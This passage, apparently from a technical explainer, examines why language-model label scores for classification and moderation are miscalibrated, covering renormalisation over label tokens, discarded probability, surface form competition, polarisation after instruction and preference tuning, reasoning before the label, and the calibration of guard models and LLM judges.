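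English has many words for particular kinds of toxic comment ("racist", "insulting", "threatening") but few for particular kinds of safe comment, so masking these narrower terms could make "toxic" scores too low. This is a guess based on vocabulary, and a model may rarely use such words when the prompt asks for one of two labels.

A hedge such as "mixed" supports neither class. If half the comments a model would call "mixed" are toxic, each class should get half of that probability, which pulls an extreme score towards 0.5. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) in effect treats all discarded probability this way. The study compared models' yes-or-no judgements about whether something was "covered" with people's judgements. Because of the leftover probability, a low value for "yes" did not imply a high value for "no", so the researchers used the difference between the two. They took a difference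 of 0 to match an even split among people, and a difference of 1 to match unanimity. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their measure is

(1 + P(yes) − P(no)) / 2 = P(yes) + (1 − M) / 2,

which gives each answer half of the discarded probability. In the toxic example it yields 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62, compared with 0.90 from renormalising. The rule suits hedges, but not uninformative tokens such as a line break.

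The absence of a hedging label is also hard to interpret. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied models acting as judges, which could return the verdict "CONFLICTING" but often took a side. In all 57 cases where they took a side in one run, "CONFLICTING" was not among the 20 most probable tokens. But the judges had written out their reasoning first, so the verdict only repeated a decision they had already stated, and its median probability was 1.000. The researchers conclude that a missing label may still have been a candidate earlier.

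Refusals could be indirect evidence of toxicity, since a model might refuse more often when a comment is abusive. Testing whether it does, and how strongly, requires labelled comments. An opening such as "The" is even weaker evidence, because the reply could continue "The comment is toxic" or "The comment is safe", and determining which requires generating more of the reply.

### Surface form competition

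Research on these tokens began with a concern about wrong answers. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer but have to share a fixed amount of probability. A multiple-choice test usually lists only one of them. In their example, the whirlpool bath question described earlier, a language model is much more likely to write "bathtub" than the listed answer, and any probability it gives to "bathtub" is lost to the listed answer.

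A correct answer in a rare wording can therefore receive a lower probability than a common wrong answer. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" the higher probability when "USA" is reworded as "U.S. of A." Generic replies such as "I don't know" also receive some probability, which leaves less for all the options.

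Holtzman and colleagues, who were concerned with accuracy rather than overconfidence, proposed dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase, so that an unusual wording no longer counts against it. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on another from 73.5% to 63.3%.

Wiegreffe and colleagues turned the idea into something measurable. For each label l, they define a semantic class G(l), which contains l and every other string with the same meaning. The amount of competition is the probability that the labels lose to the rest of their classes:

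competition = Σ [P(G(l)) − P(l)], where the sum runs over the labels.

In the toxic example, "offensive" takes 0.10 from "toxic", while "fine" and "harmless" take 0.35 from "safe", so the competition totals 0.45. It can never exceed 1 − M, which is 0.70 here. This limit is useful because nobody can list every member of a semantic class, but anyone can calculate M by adding the two label probabilities. The limit also gives the earlier condition under which synonyms cannot reverse a prediction.

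They then tried to remove the competition by changing the prompt. They tested six models of the GPT-3 generation on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using the question alone, the question with the options listed in a row, or the question with lettered options. With one solved example in the prompt, lettered options raised the label mass to nearly 100% for all six models. With two examples, competition could have changed the instruction-tuned models' predictions on at most 5% of questions.

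Accuracy did not reliably rise with label mass. Two of the base models did best with the question alone, where their label mass was lowest. Flan-T5 and text-davinci-003, the strongest models in the test, did well only when the prompt included the options.

On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Wiegreffe and colleagues showed the models the options without the question. Average label mass rose from 0 to 67%, although accuracy stayed near the level of guessing. Adding the question raised accuracy by 12 percentage points but label mass by only 3. So label mass depended mainly on whether a model had seen the options, and its knowledge of the subject affected how it divided that mass among them.

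### How much probability models discard

Those models are long out of date, but lettered options are still standard. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models this way on a benchmark of 92,000 questions. It used letters for choices, digits for scales, and "yes" and "no" for the rest, and renormalised the probabilities over those labels.

The best recent figures for label mass come from *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, by Philip Müller and colleagues. They tested base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) on 25,316 multiple-choice questions, from school science to graduate-level problems. Each of their four prompts contained three solved examples and listed the options as A to D. The table gives the mean label mass for each.

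| How the prompt ends | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct Answer:" in bold, after instructions | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| "The correct answer is", without instructions | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| "The label of the correct answer choice is", after instructions | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| An opening answer tag, after instructions | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.002 |

Müller and colleagues used the prompt in the top row for their main results because it gave the highest average label mass. Replacing it with a plain sentence without instructions more than doubled the label mass of base models, but cut that of instruction-tuned models from 0.99 to 0.36. The questions were the same each time, so the prompt format is a much more plausible explanation for swings this large than doubt about the answers.

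For reasoning models, some of the probability is missing because the model never reaches an answer. With the top prompt, Mistral's Magistral model gave no usable label probability for 8,604 questions, about a third of the total. Its reasoning tended to continue until it hit the length limit.

Under the limit from the previous section, discarding probability can't raise average confidence by more than the average amount discarded, as long as the predicted labels stay the same. For instruction-tuned models with the top prompt, that amount is 0.01, or 1 percentage point. If their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10 percentage points, at least 9 of those points would need another explanation.

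The limit is much looser for reasoning models, at 0.30, and for base models, at 0.76, where it rules out very little. But Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning made calibration worse in most of the model families they tested, even though instruction-tuned models discard almost no probability. If discarded probability were the main cause of overconfidence, one would expect base models to be the most overconfident.

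This argument relies on an average, which allows a few exceptions. If the mean discarded probability is 0.01, the labels can hold less than half of the probability in at most about 2% of cases. A moderator might still care about those cases, especially if they include the hard ones. The mean also pools several models, so a single model could discard more.

The more serious limitation is that all the labels were letters listed in the prompt. Unlike the letter B, a word label such as "toxic" has dozens of synonyms that the model could produce instead. A mean label mass of 0.99 for letters therefore doesn't show that the mass would be nearly as high for word labels, or for labels missing from the prompt.

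### Is a low label mass a sign of uncertainty?

Müller and colleagues concluded that a low label mass M mostly reflects poor understanding of the task rather than uncertainty, and they found better calibration after normalising. If their interpretation of low label mass is wrong, dividing by M erases useful information.

The evidence that label mass depends on task comprehension is weaker than it looks, because Müller and colleagues define comprehension as the average label mass, which makes the link partly true by definition. The swings between prompts are better evidence, because they show the mass changing while the questions stay the same.

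The comparison of calibration has a similar weakness. The example is a Mistral base model with the top prompt, and base models had a mean label mass of 0.24 with that prompt. A raw label probability cannot exceed the label mass M, so if this model was typical, its average raw confidence was at most 0.24, far below any reasonable accuracy. Renormalising was then almost bound to improve calibration. For an instruction-tuned model with a label mass of 0.99, the raw and renormalised scores are nearly identical, so we would learn little from comparing them.

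A harder test is whether M is higher when the model is right. Guo, Zhang and colleagues ran one with lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating models' uncertainty. One of its methods, called P(True), shows a model a question along with the model's own answer and asks whether the answer is true. The raw probability of the word "True" serves as the confidence score. It is the product of the label mass for "True" and "False" and the renormalised score R, so

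log P(True) = log M + log R.

The table gives the AUROC for each part on 500 MMLU questions, which measures how well that part alone ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. A value below 0.5 means that the part tends to rank incorrect answers higher.

| Model | M alone | Renormalised score R | Raw P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.353 | 0.674 | 0.423 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.659 |

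With Qwen3-4B, the label mass was lower when the model was right, and including it ruined a fairly good score. With Llama-3-8B, the label mass was higher when the model was right, and the raw score ranked answers slightly better than the renormalised one. Label mass can therefore carry information about correctness, but the direction of the relationship varies from model to model. Without labelled data, there is no way to know whether a low label mass should raise or lower one's confidence.

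### Word labels the model was not about to write

The P(True) experiments also measured the total probability of word labels, which was tiny. On three Qwen3 models, the median probability of "True" and "False" together was at most one in ten billion on MMLU and one in 20 million on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. On the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, the median was about one in a million on MMLU and four in a million on TriviaQA.

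This happens because the library offers the model the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" but reads the probability of the word "True". On TriviaQA, the Qwen3 models were nearly always about to write "(A" or "(B", following the prompt. On MMLU, the quoted question included its own instruction to reply with a letter, and the models usually started to answer that question instead. For up to 215 of the 500 questions, depending on the model, the most probable token was C or D, which doesn't indicate whether an answer is true. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues deleted the quoted instruction, letters were almost never the most probable token.

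The prompt supplied letters that competed with these word labels for probability. Much more of the probability should fall on the labels when a moderation prompt names "toxic" and "safe" as the only possible replies, so these figures probably aren't typical of word labels.

The renormalised scores were useful even with label masses this small. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, the raw probability of "True" ranked answers no better than chance on either dataset. Renormalising "True" against "False" at the same position raised the AUROC to 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the renormalised score beat all fourteen of the library's methods that need only a single answer.

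In another experiment, renormalising the label probabilities produced useless scores. Guo, Zhang and colleagues showed a model a reading-comprehension question and asked how many of 100 readers who had only a short note about the text would answer it correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The quoted question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and in one test Qwen3-4B would have answered with one of those letters in 118 of 120 cases. The median label mass, which is the total probability of the five permitted numbers, was about 10⁻¹⁵.

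The researchers renormalised over the numbers anyway and used the average as a forecast. Across the three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUROC of 0.49 and a Brier score of 0.47. A constant forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so the forecasts were often confidently wrong.

They then wrote the opening of the reply themselves ("Out of 100 such readers, about"), a technique called an answer stem or prefilling, and read the probabilities of the same five numbers at the next position. This raised the median label mass above one half on all nine models tested. For the three Qwen3 models, the AUROC rose to 0.62 and the Brier score fell to 0.254. That is a large improvement, but the Brier score is still slightly worse than that of always answering 0.5.

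Reading the probabilities at the wrong position can therefore produce severe overconfidence. Badhe and colleagues describe a different mechanism, in which discarded synonyms favour the rival class. Here the discarded letters were answers to another question, so no method of adding up the probabilities of words similar to "30" or "70" would have recovered a forecast from them.

### When the model goes on to write a different answer

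Renormalised scores come from the first position of the reply. If the reply opens with a full sentence, the label with the highest score may not be the answer the model gives. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens. They gave six instruction-tuned models survey questions on public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order. They then used a classifier with 99% accuracy to sort the replies by the option the model chose.

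The most probable letter differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals accounted for much of the disagreement, and the smallest model refused to answer about half of the questions. Telling models to start their answer with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but didn't eliminate it. Showing them an example that ended in "Answer: C" often increased it. With that example, the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

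On MMLU, where answers are right or wrong, Wang and colleagues found these results with a prompt that asked for a single letter:

| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found that written answers generally did better. The difference affects calibration too, because a classifier that takes its predictions from the first token loses 6 points of accuracy with the smallest Llama model, but its confidence doesn't fall to match unless the label scores are also less extreme. If a system instead shows users the written answer beside the first-token score, that score belongs to a different answer in half of the cases.

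The mismatch continued after Llama 2. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) found that the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's most probable token in the whole vocabulary was one of the option letters for only 9.5% of MMLU questions. By contrast, Müller and colleagues found a label mass of 0.99 for similar models, using a prompt with solved examples and a firm instruction to give only the letter.

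The letters' relative probabilities could still be informative even when a letter was rarely the most probable token. On SciQ, a set of fairly easy science questions, a letter was the most probable token for Llama-3.1-8B only 2.4% of the time, yet choosing the most probable *letter* gave the right answer 97.1% of the time. The calibration error was just 0.007, though a low error is easy to achieve when accuracy is that high. Gemma-2-9B got only 31.8% of the same questions right. Prefilling its reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" raised that to 98.3%, so the model already had the information it needed to answer them.

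Prefilling also improved calibration in most of the tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a measure similar to ECE fell from 0.206 to 0.129 and cross-entropy fell from 0.815 to 0.616. These results don't isolate the effect of discarding probability, because the added words change the odds between the labels as well as their total probability, and accuracy also rose. Prefilling takes little extra compute and leaves less probability to discard.

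A high label mass can also be misleading, because a reply can begin with a label token without giving that label as its answer. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". The "A" is only an article, but its probability counts towards M and towards option A. The same can happen with word labels. If the label token is the capitalised "Safe", a reply that starts "Safe to say this is abusive" would count towards "safe".

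Guo, Zhang and colleagues found a case that affects grading in OpenCompass, a package for evaluating models. In one of its grading prompts, a judge model receives a question with lettered options and a candidate answer, and must reply A if the candidate is correct and B if it is not. The researchers ran a Llama 3 judge on 500 pairs of prompts, changing the order of the options within each pair. When the right option's letter was also the letter of the wrong verdict, the judge gave the wrong verdict 44 times. When they moved the right option to C or D, it did so only once. Every reply in the original order was a valid verdict, so a check for invalid replies would not have caught these errors. Catching them requires comparing the verdicts with known answers, or changing the letters and seeing whether the verdicts change with them.

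## Why label scores gather near 0 and 1

A model can put almost all of its probability on the label tokens and still give nearly every comment a "toxic" score of 0.01 or 0.99. This gathering at the extremes, or polarisation, often comes with overconfidence, but either can occur alone. If a classifier scores 100 comments at 0.99 and 99 of them are toxic, its scores are polarised and well calibrated. Scores of 0.70 for 100 comments are overconfident if only 55 of the comments are toxic, even though none of the scores is near 1.

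Extreme scores are correct when the cases are clear and the model is accurate. Most comments under a recipe are plainly harmless, and a good classifier should score them close to 0. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so if it is right 98% of the time, most of its scores must be extreme.

If a classifier scores everything near 0 or 1, it becomes more overconfident as its accuracy falls. Its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by nearly its error rate, which is the largest gap possible because confidence can't exceed 1. If it is wrong in 25% of cases, its average confidence is nearly 25 percentage points too high.

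### How logit differences become extreme scores

The table shows how the score for one of two labels rises with d, the difference between their logits. The last column gives the number of errors a calibrated classifier would make in 1,000 cases with that score.

| d | Odds between the labels | Score | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 269 |
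| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 119 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 | 47 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 | 7 |
| 7 | 1,097 to 1 | 0.9991 | 1 |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.99995 | 0.05 |

A difference of 5 is justified only if the model is wrong in fewer than one in a hundred such cases.

Suppose some stage of training doubles every difference d. The score of a comment with d = 1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88, and the score of one with d = 3 rises from 0.953 to 0.998. Accuracy and AUROC don't change, because the favoured labels and the order of the comments stay the same. To explain why scores gather near 0 and 1, we therefore need to find out what makes the differences large.

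### The same formula before and after instruction tuning

The most direct evidence comes from the census income task of Cruz and colleagues, because they scored base models and their instruction-tuned versions with the same renormalising formula. In the test, the models received ten facts about each of 160,000 people.

The question suits this purpose because two people who match on all ten facts can have different incomes. A conventional statistical model that Cruz and colleagues trained on 1.5 million other records was right 82% of the time, with an ECE that rounded to zero, so its average confidence must have been about 0.82. A language model that is sure about nearly everyone therefore has to be overconfident.

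The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B shows the change most clearly:

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | −0.07 | +0.22 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Average confidence rose from about 0.63 to about 0.91, with no gain in accuracy or ranking. (The base model's ECE is larger than its underconfidence of 0.07 because Cruz and colleagues computed ECE on the probability of a high income, so a general tilt towards one answer also counts.)

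Renormalising divides by the label mass, which raises confidence in base models too, yet the base model's scores were still too low on average. This counts against the view that renormalising causes the overconfidence.

Discarded probability may still have contributed to the tuned model's error. It could explain all 22 points only if the tuned model's average label mass was about 0.78 or less, and some prompts do produce masses that low. We also can't use this comparison, or other tests with lettered options, to estimate how much masking inflates a score for a word label such as "toxic".

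ECE rose after tuning in six of the eight pairs, but it fell from 0.25 to 0.19 for Yi 34B and from 0.17 to 0.16 for Mixtral 8x7B. The Brier score improved in three pairs. The worst results came from the two tuned Gemma models, which confidently predicted a high income for everyone and were right 37% of the time. The base models weren't good at this task either. Llama 3 70B was underconfident before tuning and overconfident after it, with a larger error.

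Some of the base models' underconfidence may come from how Cruz and colleagues computed the scores. They averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that gives the letter A a probability of 0.8, whichever answer A stands for, gets a score of 0.5.

They also varied how much they told the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B about each person. Nobody can predict income well from place of birth and race alone, and both versions became less confident as facts were removed. But the tuned model's scores were much more spread out. Across the sets of facts, their standard deviation was between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base model. The largest possible value is 0.5, which occurs when half the scores are 0 and half are 1.

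With all ten facts, the base model's scores stayed in a narrow band around 0.5 but still ranked people by income rather well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Tuning raised the AUROC only to 0.86. These results are consistent with tuning stretching the existing differences between scores and slightly improving the ranking.

### Polarisation in other models and tasks

Predicting census incomes is an unusual test, and it has only two options, the simplest case. Müller and colleagues looked for the same effect in models from five developers, using the multiple-choice questions described earlier. Many of the instruction-tuned models repeatedly put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, but Mistral's did not.

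The before-and-after evidence covers only three of the five developers: Meta, Qwen and Mistral. The study had no base version of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and the researchers excluded Google's base model from this experiment because it put too little probability on the letters. Mistral is the exception to the pattern, but the results for Meta and Qwen, on questions that do have definite answers, agree with the census results.

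This kind of collapse can be hard to see from ECE, since a constant confidence has a low ECE whenever it is close to the accuracy. A constant 0.99 has an ECE of 0.02 if accuracy is 97% and 0.44 if accuracy is 55%, but it is equally uninformative in both cases. Müller and colleagues found higher ECE on harder questions and concluded that label probabilities become unreliable when a question requires reasoning. But collapsed scores would produce the same pattern because models make more errors on harder questions, so the shape of the score distribution is better evidence.

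The tuned Llama 3 70B had polarised scores on the census task but ranked people exactly as well as its base version. Müller and colleagues' claim that a polarised model has lost all ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is therefore too strong as a general rule. The ranking has to be checked for each model, because the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 can still be informative but is lost if both scores become 1.

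Among models that write out their reasoning before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their label probabilities collapsed onto it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options, and their probabilities stayed more spread out and were calibrated about as well as those of base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not test it without access to the developers' methods.

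Magistral's result should be treated with some caution. The researchers cut off the model's unfinished reasoning, added a sentence saying that it was time to answer with one letter, and read the probabilities at that point. This forced ending could itself affect how the probability is distributed.

### Why next-token training should produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models start out better calibrated. They point out that calibration depends on which replies count as the same answer. Their theory uses a function that sorts every possible reply into one of a fixed number of classes. For moderation, the function might put "toxic", "offensive" and "This comment is abusive" in one class, and "safe" and "harmless" in another.

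The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its replies. The model predicts the class with the largest sum, and that sum is its confidence. A model is calibrated for a grouping of replies into classes if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.70 are right 70% of the time. The same model can be calibrated for one grouping and not for another. Renormalising over two label tokens isn't a grouping, because it drops the reply "offensive" instead of assigning it to a class.

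The central theorem links calibration to cross-entropy, the penalty that developers minimise when they train a base model. Suppose a model has confidence of 0.70 on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering the probability of every reply in the top class, until the class has 0.60, changes the expected penalty for choosing the class as follows:

before: −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

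after: −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.673.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for a grouping exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its cross-entropy. If training removes every easy improvement, a base model should be calibrated.

The "if" is an assumption with only partial proofs. An improvement is easy only if the model can compute, before writing the first token, how likely each class of answer is. This is hardly a restriction when the answer is a single letter, because the next-token probabilities are already the answer probabilities. The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text.

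To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions. They drew 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

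They also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. The base models whose answer distributions were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the difference between base and tuned models does.

These experiments measure the frequency of sampled answers, not renormalised label scores. Their results also don't fully match the census results, where the base models had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.25. One possible reason is that a census record followed by a lettered question about income is unlike most training text. Another is that Nakkiran and colleagues put five solved examples in each prompt, while Cruz and colleagues used none.

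### Training on rewards and preferences

Instruction tuning usually has several stages, only some of which encourage overconfidence. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example replies with the same cross-entropy penalty used in pretraining. In later stages, they train it to produce replies that people prefer or that earn a high reward.

Training on a reward can favour more extreme probabilities than training on cross-entropy. Suppose that annotators call 60% of a certain kind of comment toxic, and the model earns 1 point for matching the annotator and 0 otherwise. Answering "toxic" every time earns 0.60 points on average. Answering "toxic" 60% of the time and "safe" 40% of the time earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The average reward is highest when the model puts all the probability on "toxic", whereas cross-entropy is lowest when it puts 0.60 there. Developers often add a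 penalty for moving too far from the original model, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The comparison covers only one base model, but it suggests that preference training harms calibration more than learning to follow instructions does.

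According to Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, training a model on a pair of replies tends to make it favour the preferred one too strongly. If 70% of people prefer reply 1 to reply 2, the model's probability for reply 1, renormalised over the two, often ends up above 0.70. They call this preference collapse, and argue that it generalises to the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions, so that a tuned model strongly favours one letter even when that letter is wrong.

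One study measured confidence by renormalising over the four answer letters and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 14% and 20% in several preference-trained models. After further training on question-and-answer data, the ECEs fell to between 2% and 7%. The formula hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the models' probabilities. Changing the model can therefore remove most of the error while the rescaling stays in place, though this doesn't prove that preference collapse caused the original error.

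### Reasoning before the label

When a model reasons before it answers, the label score depends on the reasoning it happened to write. Each run produces one sequence of reasoning, or trace, and the score is the probability of "toxic" given the comment *and* that trace. The probability of "toxic" given the comment alone is an average over all the traces the model might have written:

P(toxic | comment) = Σ P(trace | comment) × P(toxic | comment, trace).

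Suppose a moderator runs the model ten times on a borderline comment. Six traces end with the verdict that it is an insult, and the score after each is 0.99. The other four end with the verdict that it is a joke, and the score is 0.01. The average is (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.01) / 10, or about 0.60, but no single run gives a score near that.

If 60% of such comments are toxic, and a trace's conclusion is unrelated to whether the comment is toxic, a single run is right 52% of the time but has a confidence of 0.99. The average score over many runs, 0.60, would be calibrated. This overconfidence can occur even when the labels hold all the probability, because the label only repeats the conclusion of the trace, such as "so this is an insult".

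A high score after reasoning isn't necessarily a mistake, though. While reasoning, the model may have noticed something decisive, such as a slur it would otherwise have missed. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of confidence that models state in words. Confidence before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, and confidence afterwards estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. If the reasoning is informative, the second can justifiably be more extreme than the first.

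In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with and without reasoning on two tasks, detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that a reference document doesn't support. In both conditions they supplied the opening of the final answer, so that a label had to come next, and the label probabilities typically summed to nearly 1 before renormalising. Discarded probability therefore can't explain the differences they found between the two conditions.

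With reasoning, a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned for safety scored most texts below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that it misclassified. Without reasoning, more of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Chegini and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning after each token and read the label probabilities. In one example, the probability of the "unsafe" label for a safe input rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the reasoning.

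The same upward trend appeared in the average over all the safe texts that a model finally called unsafe. Part of that trend comes from how the texts were selected, since every one had to finish above 50%. The size of the rise is more informative, because the average approached certainty when it could have levelled off at, say, 70%.

Confident errors are a problem when a classifier has to keep false alarms rare. If more than 1% of safe texts score near 1, the team has to set the threshold above those scores to keep false alarms at 1%, and most unsafe texts then fall below it too. At that limit, the fine-tuned safety model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning made it more accurate overall. The effect depends on how many confident errors the model makes. On one set of questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B made few false alarms,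 and reasoning raised the share of unsupported answers it caught from 26.6% to 70.6%.

The ten-run example may be misleading about how often traces disagree. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) studied a safety classifier for text and images that reasons before its verdict. Of its scores, 99.8% were at 0 or 1, and two traces drawn for the same input led to different verdicts in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Na's earlier text-only paper, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), also found that new traces almost never changed the verdict.

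When an input's traces split six to four, two random traces disagree 48% of the time. With a disagreement rate of 2.5%, at most about 5% of the texts can be as evenly split as the borderline comment above. Averaging over traces would therefore leave nearly all of this classifier's scores unchanged, and most of its confident errors must recur in every run.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models reasoning about mathematics were, by contrast, underconfident. The most common answer among 50 replies was almost always right, but its share of the replies was much lower than its accuracy, so the averaged confidence was too low. Results are also mixed for confidence stated in words. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models more confident in their wrong answers, while *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that considering alternatives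 and backtracking improved calibration. Reasoning reliably makes the score after a single trace more extreme in the safety classifiers above, but its general effect on calibration depends on the model, the task and what one measures.

### Safety classifiers and graders in use

Many of the language models that developers use as classifiers are trained for that specific job. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of whether this training fixes the models' scores, in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They examined nine guard models, which check users' messages to a chatbot and its replies, on 12 benchmarks. They renormalised over the two label tokens each model uses, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

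Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with confidence between 90% and 100%. For users' messages, the average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama Guard. For chatbots' replies, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. ECE also differed greatly between benchmarks. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of messages and 33.8% on another, so a team can't assume that a guard model's published calibration will hold for its own traffic.

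*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the most accurate guards it tested but have high calibration errors, and that Qwen3Guard makes many errors with confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard was the best calibrated, with an average ECE of 8.75%. It uses how well each class accounts for the text to score it, instead of predicting a label directly.

Calibration also differs between families of guard models. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that training Llama Guard models to respond consistently to paraphrases cut their ECE by 35 to 40%, but ECE for Llama Guard 3 was still between 0.23 and 0.29. IBM's Granite Guardian models were relatively well calibrated even before this training. IBM also describes a softmax over two label tokens as the way to score them, so that method doesn't seem to make large calibration errors inevitable.

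Na's own alternative feeds the model's internal representation of the text into a small trained classifier instead of using label tokens. Its ECE is 4.3%. The comparison with the reasoning guard isn't controlled, because the two have different underlying models and training objectives.

Models that grade other models' work also give overconfident scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a judge compare 490 pairs of answers and read the probability that answer A was better. Most of these probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. In the bin where the judge gave A an average chance of 3%, A won 31% of the time. The average gap between probability and outcome, with each bin weighted equally, was 0.27, compared with 0.12 when the judge stated a probability in words. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also describe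 overconfidence as a general problem in such graders.

### When several labels are correct

Some polarised scores arise because the formula doesn't suit tasks where several labels can apply. A comment can be both insulting and threatening, but renormalised scores must sum to 1, so both labels can't score 0.9. If a model is allowed to list every label that applies, one might expect its first set of scores to be split between those labels.

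In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models list the emotions in short texts, the moral themes in others, and the contents of boxes after a series of moves. At each label the model wrote, they applied a softmax over the first tokens of all the possible labels. The larger and fine-tuned models typically put nearly all the probability on one label, wrote it, and then put nearly all of it on a different label.

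A label's low score at the first step is therefore weak evidence of whether it applies. Labels that the model wrote second often had a probability near 0 just before it wrote the first. In a set of tweets labelled with 11 emotions, the label ranked second at the first step was not the one the model wrote next in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. If the model would answer "insulting, threatening", a first-step score of 0.99 for "insulting" and 0.01 for "threatening" mostly reflects the order in which it lists them. A moderator who reads the 0.01 as the chance that the comment contains a threat will be badly wrong, even if the model understood the comment well.

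## Multi-token labels and truncated probability lists

Many class names are longer than one token. A bank that sorts customers' questions, for example, may need to separate "card arrival" from "card delivery estimate". A score based only on the first token can't separate labels that begin with the same token, and it can also include probability from unrelated words. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives the example of "Ab", which is the first token of the label "Abbreviation" but could also begin "Ability" or "About".

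Researchers often avoid multi-token labels by renaming the classes, for instance by using "great" for "very positive", or by using letters. If they keep the full names, they have to combine the probabilities of several tokens, and two methods that look almost the same can pick different classes.

### Normalising once or at every token

The probability that a model writes a label of n tokens is a product, in which each token's probability depends on the tokens before it:

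P(label) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × ... × p(tₙ | t₁, ..., tₙ₋₁).

Estienne and colleagues compute this product for every label and divide each product by their sum, so they normalise only once. The alternative is to mask and renormalise at every token, which means keeping only the tokens that could continue one of the labels and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. A label's score is then the product of its tokens' rescaled probabilities.

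Take three labels, "personal attack", "personal data" and "safe", with made-up probabilities:

| Position | Token | Raw probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | personal | 0.40 | 0.67 |
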